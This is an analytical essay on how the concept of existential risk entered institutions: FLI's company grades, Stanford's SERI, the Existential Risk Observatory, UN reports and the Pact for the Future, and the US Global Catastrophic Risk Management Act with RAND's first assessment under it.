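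The grades measure preparation, so an F does not mean that a company's current models are likely to kill anyone. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and FLI admits that it can't check most of their claims. Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and still failed, so not responding doesn't fully explain the low marks. The choice of reviewers also matters, because at least two of them, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, are well known for warning about advanced AI. A panel of sceptics might have marked more generously or rejected the category altogether.

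In this category, FLI asks companies to account for existential risk. It says it included the category partly because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address that risk.

### The Stanford course that became an initiative

At Stanford, the term came into use through teaching. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science whom he had never met, and asked if he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards immediately agreed. They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019 and were surprised by the interest. By its second year, the course had about 100 students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). The course covered nuclear war, climate change, natural or engineered pandemics, and uncontrollable AI.

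The course drew the attention of Open Philanthropy and of Stanford's effective altruism group, whose president, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, helped design the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). SERI opened on 15 May 2020, with Luby and Edwards in charge. It offered undergraduates $7,500 each for summer research, and Open Philanthropy funded 10 to 20 projects. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal. Climate change was the most common topic, and others included nuclear policy and bioengineering.

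SERI has "existential risks" in its name, but its stated goal was to prevent "global catastrophic risks", which it defined as risks that could destroy civilisation or drive the species extinct. That definition is much narrower than the usual one, which includes recoverable disasters. Luby's explanation was closer to Bostrom's definition. He described the worst outcomes short of extinction as a loss of all science and art "with no hope of recovery". The course therefore did not count COVID-19 among them, even though the initiative's first year began in lockdown.

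Open Philanthropy first supported the initiative in December 2019, before its public launch. In January 2021 it recommended another $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, career support, speakers and faculty, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Other funders close to effective altruism later gave smaller sums, including $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

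This was field-building, meaning deliberate work to create a research area through posts, courses, conferences, grants and new organisations. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made the case for it in *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors. It argued that a student who takes an interest at 19 might be an influential scientist or official at 45, and that other leading universities might copy Stanford. It admitted that the results would be slow and hard to measure, and that a course is only one of many influences on a student's career. Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research for the recommendation and disclosed that it had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the recommendation was not a fully independent second opinion.

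The initiative ran summer fellowships with researchers from the Oxford institute. Its April 2021 conference brought together the AI researcher Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated a nuclear arms treaty with Russia. Its best-known offshoot is SERI MATS, a training programme that paired newcomers with experienced researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The programme later became a separate organisation called MATS.

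The parent initiative has stayed broader. Its 2025 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, and how these problems interact with the policies meant to reduce them. The 2026 symposium was titled "Emerging Technologies & Existential Risk". Luby's laboratory, which works with SERI, lists its subjects as nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism, other dangers from biotechnology, catastrophic accidents and misuse, extreme climate change and environmental damage.

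These are close to the threats in the original course, but researchers now pay more attention to how one disaster might set off another. Trond Undheim, for example, has published scenarios in which failures spread between AI, the climate, synthetic biology and financial markets. The laboratory's list of publications on existential risk also includes a study of teenagers' mental health after floods in Bangladesh, which is useful research but stretches the label a long way.

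### The Existential Risk Observatory and public opinion

Otto Barten, a Dutch physicist and sustainable energy engineer, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021, after deciding that existential risks mattered even more than climate change. The organisation began without outside donors and aimed to raise the subject in newspapers and at public events, so that voters and politicians would know about it. One of its first goals was to publish three articles in leading Dutch media and three in leading American ones.

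Barten has described his organisation in TIME as working to reduce "existential risk" by informing the public debate, and in Salon as working to reduce "human extinction risk". Bostrom distinguishes the two. The Observatory merged them in publicity reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Existential Risk Observatory*, which said that Oxford researchers put the risk of human extinction in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord's one-in-six estimate covered all existential catastrophes, including those that leave survivors. It was also his personal judgement, which the phrase "recent research" tends to hide.

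At first the Observatory covered several dangers. It organised what it called Europe's first existential risk conference, whose speakers included a climate campaigner and a nuclear weapons activist. It also ran advertising campaigns to compare messages about AI, climate, pandemics and personal impact. By late 2024, Barten was describing its work as reducing "AI existential risk".

The Observatory also tries to measure whether its approach works. In 2023 it asked people in the United States and the Netherlands about the causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video about AI, and then asked them again. This design can show whether people took in the message, but it's a poor test of lasting belief. Someone who watched a video about AI and extinction a few minutes ago will still have AI in mind, and may also guess which answer the researchers hope for. A stronger test would show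 a comparison group an unrelated video and question everyone again after several weeks.

According to the Observatory's own measurements, about 15% of Americans were aware of existential risk from AI in late 2024. Barten thought low awareness was a major reason why laws such as SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, did not pass. Low awareness can't fully explain the bill's failure, because California's legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Awareness may still matter for a treaty, which would need support in many countries over a long period.

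Barten proposed such a treaty in TIME in November 2024. He then developed it with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in a paper that the Existential Risk Observatory announced as *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Countries would agree on a threshold of computing power, and developers training a model above it would have to accept audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development only if the risk became unacceptable, which is why the treaty is "conditional".

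By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a possible pause if their competitors stopped too, but FLI noted that they had not said what would trigger a pause or who would judge. Barten's proposed treaty specifies both. It is weaker on enforcement, because a government might gain a commercial or military advantage by cheating, and outsiders might not notice.

The Observatory has urged funders to judge projects by how many people they make aware of existential risk, so that more people "would end up knowing that AI could kill their families". There is some tension here between informing a debate and trying to win it, since a reader who studied the arguments carefully and found them unconvincing would be better informed but might not count as a success.

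### Donors and the focus on AI

In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it promoted priorities that benefited FLI's supporters and ignored harms that AI was already causing. Her objection goes further than Cremer and Kemp's complaint about wealthy backers, because she thought the choice of which dangers to emphasize served those backers.

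Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI's later record partly supports him. Its 2026 index has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety. FLI added two of the nine that year, on safety incidents and military use. It also gave a failing grade to xAI, the company Musk founded, which had fallen from fourth place to seventh, and this suggests that FLI is not run for his benefit.

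FLI's answer on narrowing is less convincing. *Our mission* still lists nuclear war, climate change and biological risks among FLI's concerns. Yet in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), FLI introduced itself as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", and AI dominates its current campaigns. FLI may be right to concentrate on the danger it considers most urgent, but people who learn the term "existential risk" from FLI or the Observatory could easily take it to mean AI killing everyone.

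Money only partly explains this shift. Barten had no outside donor when he started, and Buterin's gift was large enough to free FLI from most other funders. Donors have more influence through what they choose to expand than through any instructions they give. In 2020, Stanford's students most wanted to work on climate change, but the programme that outgrew the initiative trained people to work on AI, and much of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

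## "Existential risk" in United Nations documents and United States law

Until 2020, most mentions of existential risks in UN documents concerned nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive, and found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The archive held very little about other existential risks, or about existential risks as a single category. Boyd and Wilson thought member states should push for UN work on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as some already did for nuclear weapons and asteroids.

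This count, like the count of academic papers, measures vocabulary better than effort. The World Health Organization, for example, had prepared for pandemics for decades, mostly without calling them existential. The figures are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the UN was neglecting these dangers. They are better evidence that hardly anyone at the UN was using the general category of existential risk. That makes them a useful baseline, because the Secretary-General began using the category a year later.

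### From Oxford to the Secretary-General's office

Researchers had been trying to interest diplomats in the subject for several years. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017), a report backed by Finland's foreign ministry, recommended that countries plan and rehearse together for engineered pandemics, since most existing plans were national and assumed modest outbreaks. It also suggested that the lack of agreed rules might be holding back safe research on climate engineering. Most broadly, it recommended building international support for reducing existential risk, because such risks typically cross borders and generations. A country that works to reduce one gets only a small share of the benefit, and people not yet born can't contribute.

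Toby Ord had a more direct route, writing a short essay on existential risks for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report* in 2020, the year he published *The Precipice*. The UN then asked him to advise on a major report by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, Moorhouse and Balwit (2021) describe two points he made. One was that the term "future generations" covers more than today's youth. The other was that bodies such as the UN should start work on dangers worse than COVID-19, up to and including existential ones. Both points are in the finished report. By then, people at the Oxford and Cambridge centres and the Future of Life Institute had been talking to UN officials for at least five years.

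These contacts continued after the report came out. In 2023, the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific bodies, published a briefing note on hazards with "catastrophic or existential potential". They then commissioned a longer review, working with the Cambridge centre and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

### What Guterres proposed in 2021

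When the United Nations turned 75, its member states asked Guterres for recommendations, and he responded with *Our Common Agenda* (2021). Most of its 60 pages deal with vaccines, poverty, human rights, the climate and UN reform, and the section on major risks is five paragraphs long.

In paragraph 97, Guterres wrote that some global risks are "even existential", and explained that with nuclear weapons "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". He did not mention permanent collapse or the loss of humanity's potential, so his usage is closer to extinction risk than to Bostrom's definition. He added that new technology, climate change and diseases that spread from animals meant that "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" could now come from several connected sources.

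Paragraph 98 calls for better definitions of these three grades of risk, but Guterres added: "We cannot, however, wait for an agreement on definitions before we act." He compared this to the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Acting without agreed definitions is reasonable for measures that would help in almost any disaster, but it is less helpful for choosing between dangers, because almost any serious problem can qualify without a definition.

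In paragraph 26 of the report, Guterres called the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale "an existential risk to humanity". Disinformation could make a pandemic or a war harder to deal with, but it is hard to see how it could cause extinction by itself. Moorhouse and Balwit, who otherwise welcomed the report, considered Guterres's wording a misuse of the term.

Guterres also considered a much shorter timescale than Bostrom. He asked governments to consider the 10.9 billion people expected to be born this century. Someone who rejects longtermism could accept everything Guterres wrote about risk.

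His practical proposals did not depend on knowing which disaster would come next. He wanted a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years, drawing on outside experts as well as the UN's own data. He also proposed an Emergency Platform, a set of arrangements rather than a permanent body, to bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and specialists. It would start automatically once a crisis was large enough, whatever the cause, under rules agreed beforehand on who would take part, who would pay and when it would end.

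The automatic start was the most ambitious part. It could save weeks of argument at the beginning of a crisis, but governments would no longer decide case by case whether the UN should take charge.

### What states accepted in 2024

Guterres suggested a Summit of the Future to consider these ideas, and it took place in September 2024. At the summit, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future by consensus, after a large majority refused to consider a late Russian amendment. The Pact is a political commitment, so states have no legal duty to carry it out. In its second paragraph, states declare that they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", without defining either term.

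Earlier drafts of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) already contained the phrase. In the 17 July version, the same paragraph refers to "a growing range of catastrophic and existential risks" and warns that the world could tip "irreversibly" into a future of crisis and breakdown. The final text leaves out "irreversibly" and adds that many of the risks result from human choices.

The negotiators may simply have found the draft too gloomy. They probably did not have Bostrom's definition in mind, which, used carefully, would have given them a reason to keep the word. None of the 58 actions listed at the front of the July draft mentions existential risk. Nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies have separate actions, much as they had separate UN processes before.

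The Pact removed most of the Emergency Platform's force, including its automatic start. According to *Action 54(a)*, a page in the United Nations' public tracker of the Pact, states agreed only to "consider approaches" to improving the UN's response to "complex global shocks". Any new approach must stay within existing powers, avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies and involve consultation with member states. The Pact defines a complex global shock as an event that badly disrupts many countries and several sectors at once, a far lower threshold than extinction. Armed conflict does not count by itself, although its wider effects might, so even the outbreak of a nuclear war would not clearly meet the definition.

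Guterres's office set up an internal team and prepared a short paper on the subject in the first half of 2025. It planned to consult member states in the last quarter of that year and promised standard operating procedures by December. In January 2026, the tracker still listed the consultation as the next step.

### A risk report without the word "existential"

The five-yearly risk report did appear, in a different form, as the United Nations' first *Global Risk Report*. The United Nations (2024) ran an online survey for it between February and May 2024 and kept 1,111 responses, 83 of them from member states. Finland, which had backed the 2017 report, was one of five governments that funded the new one. Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, covered the findings in August 2025, more than a year after the survey closed.

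The report does not use the word "existential". It says that the UN has no definition of "global risks" and, for its own purposes, defines a global risk as something that would significantly harm "a large portion of humanity and the planet". Three years after Guterres asked for better definitions, his office had defined only the broadest category.

Respondents rated the likelihood and severity of 28 risks on scales from one to seven, and the UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. They also rated how well international institutions could spot each risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage. The table shows how they ranked some dangers that existential risk researchers often study.

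| Risk | Rank for importance | Importance score | Preparedness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event, such as an asteroid impact or solar flare | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

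The method makes it difficult for an existential risk to rank highly. Scores above 14 suggest that the UN multiplied the two ratings. If so, a moderately severe problem that is certain to happen, rated five for severity and seven for likelihood, would score 35. A very unlikely disaster that kills everyone would score at most 14 if respondents rated its likelihood as two. Respondents also had no way to distinguish a pandemic that killed 50 million people from human extinction, because both could receive the top severity rating, "extremely severe impact".

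The survey is still useful for learning what officials and experts worry about, its stated purpose, but it has little in common with the assessment of extreme risks that paragraph 100 seemed to promise. The UN has committed to a second edition by December 2026, which would track changes in perception and report on efforts to reduce the risks.

### The missing envoy

Guterres also wanted a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who would press UN bodies to consider people not yet born. In the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact, states only "take note" of this proposal, but they agreed to hold a high-level meeting in 2028 to review progress on the declaration.

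Soon after the summit, a senior UN official announced that Guterres would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". Daniella Tilbury, formerly Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, recounts in *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026) that the member states' budget committee instead declined to fund the post in June 2025. On the tracker page *Paragraph 32(a)*, the United Nations says the appointment is "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and continuing reforms. Nobody had filled the post by August 2026.

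Some less visible work went ahead. Guterres's office began setting up a network of staff responsible for future generations across UN agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands formed a group of supportive states. Tilbury thinks these routine arrangements may eventually matter more than an envoy. She also notes that the European Commission moved faster, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. The strategy covers housing, jobs, health care and inherited wealth, which have little to do with human extinction.

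### The American definition

The United States Congress did define the term. In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk, and Congress passed a revised version that December as part of the annual defence bill. The resulting Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition is narrower than Bostrom's because it excludes any disaster that leaves survivors.

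The Act separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It also defines a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats". The Senate bill defined these as threats that could seriously harm or destroy civilisation worldwide, or cause human extinction. Congress removed extinction from the enacted definition, which covers threats that could destroy critical infrastructure, cause its systemic failure, or significantly harm civilisation.

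Threats of extinction still fall within the law, since anything that killed everyone would also harm civilisation. The change mainly lowered the threshold. A cyberattack that destroyed much of the American electricity grid could arguably count as a "global catastrophic and existential threat", although it would be neither global nor existential in the ordinary sense. The new wording suits the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, which must carry out the Act and already plan for infrastructure failures.

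Under the Act, the department must assess these risks over the next 30 years and report to Congress every ten years. It must also plan how to provide food, water, shelter and other basic needs after a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise. The law's most practical requirements are therefore for disasters that leave survivors, though they could also prevent extinction indirectly by keeping a damaged society from collapsing further.

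RAND, which runs a research centre for the department, carried out the first assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues examined six hazards and concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

They attributed the increase to hazards that people create or make worse, including natural and engineered pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change. AI was harder to assess. It might destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure or leave people with less control over events, and it could also make several of the other hazards worse. The risk from supervolcanoes changes little from decade to decade, and people can do little to prevent an eruption. Asteroids and comets are more manageable because astronomers can find dangerous objects early and space agencies are learning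 to deflect them.

RAND's approach was therefore closer to older existential risk research, which studied hazards one at a time, but RAND also looked at shared causes such as weak international cooperation and fast technological change.

### Borrowed concept or familiar phrase

The UN discussed human extinction long before Bostrom defined existential risk. At a special session on disarmament in 1978, the General Assembly warned of an "unprecedented threat of self-extinction" from the build-up of weapons. Guterres called climate change a "direct existential threat" in 2018, three years before *Our Common Agenda*. Leaders of small island states have also used such language for years, often about the survival of their own countries. Searches of academic databases also turn up this meaning. Diplomats could therefore have agreed to the Pact's second paragraph without having heard of Bostrom or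 Ord.

This explains the word "existential", but not the way *Our Common Agenda* groups the risks. Guterres put nuclear war, engineered disease and technological accidents into one category and graded them from extreme to "global catastrophic" to existential. Boyd and Wilson had found almost no trace of such a category at the UN a year earlier, and few people outside the field use the phrase "global catastrophic risk". *Global existential risks* (2023), a paper from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, explained existential risk through longtermism and predicted that the prominence of longtermism's founders and their institutes would put it on the 2024 summit's agenda.

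Ord's advice probably influenced *Our Common Agenda* directly, although his exact contribution to the wording is unknown. The American Act also seems to draw on existential risk research. Its list of dangers includes supervolcanoes and asteroids alongside nuclear war and emerging technology, a combination that is standard among existential risk researchers but unusual in a homeland security law.

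The Pact, by contrast, keeps the phrase "catastrophic and existential risks" but does not define the category or give anyone the job of dealing with it. Most of the governments that approved it probably saw the phrase as a strong way to describe dangers they already recognised. Repeating Boyd and Wilson's count for documents since 2021 would be a useful test, especially if it separated texts that treat existential risks as a group from those that apply the word "existential" to a single danger.
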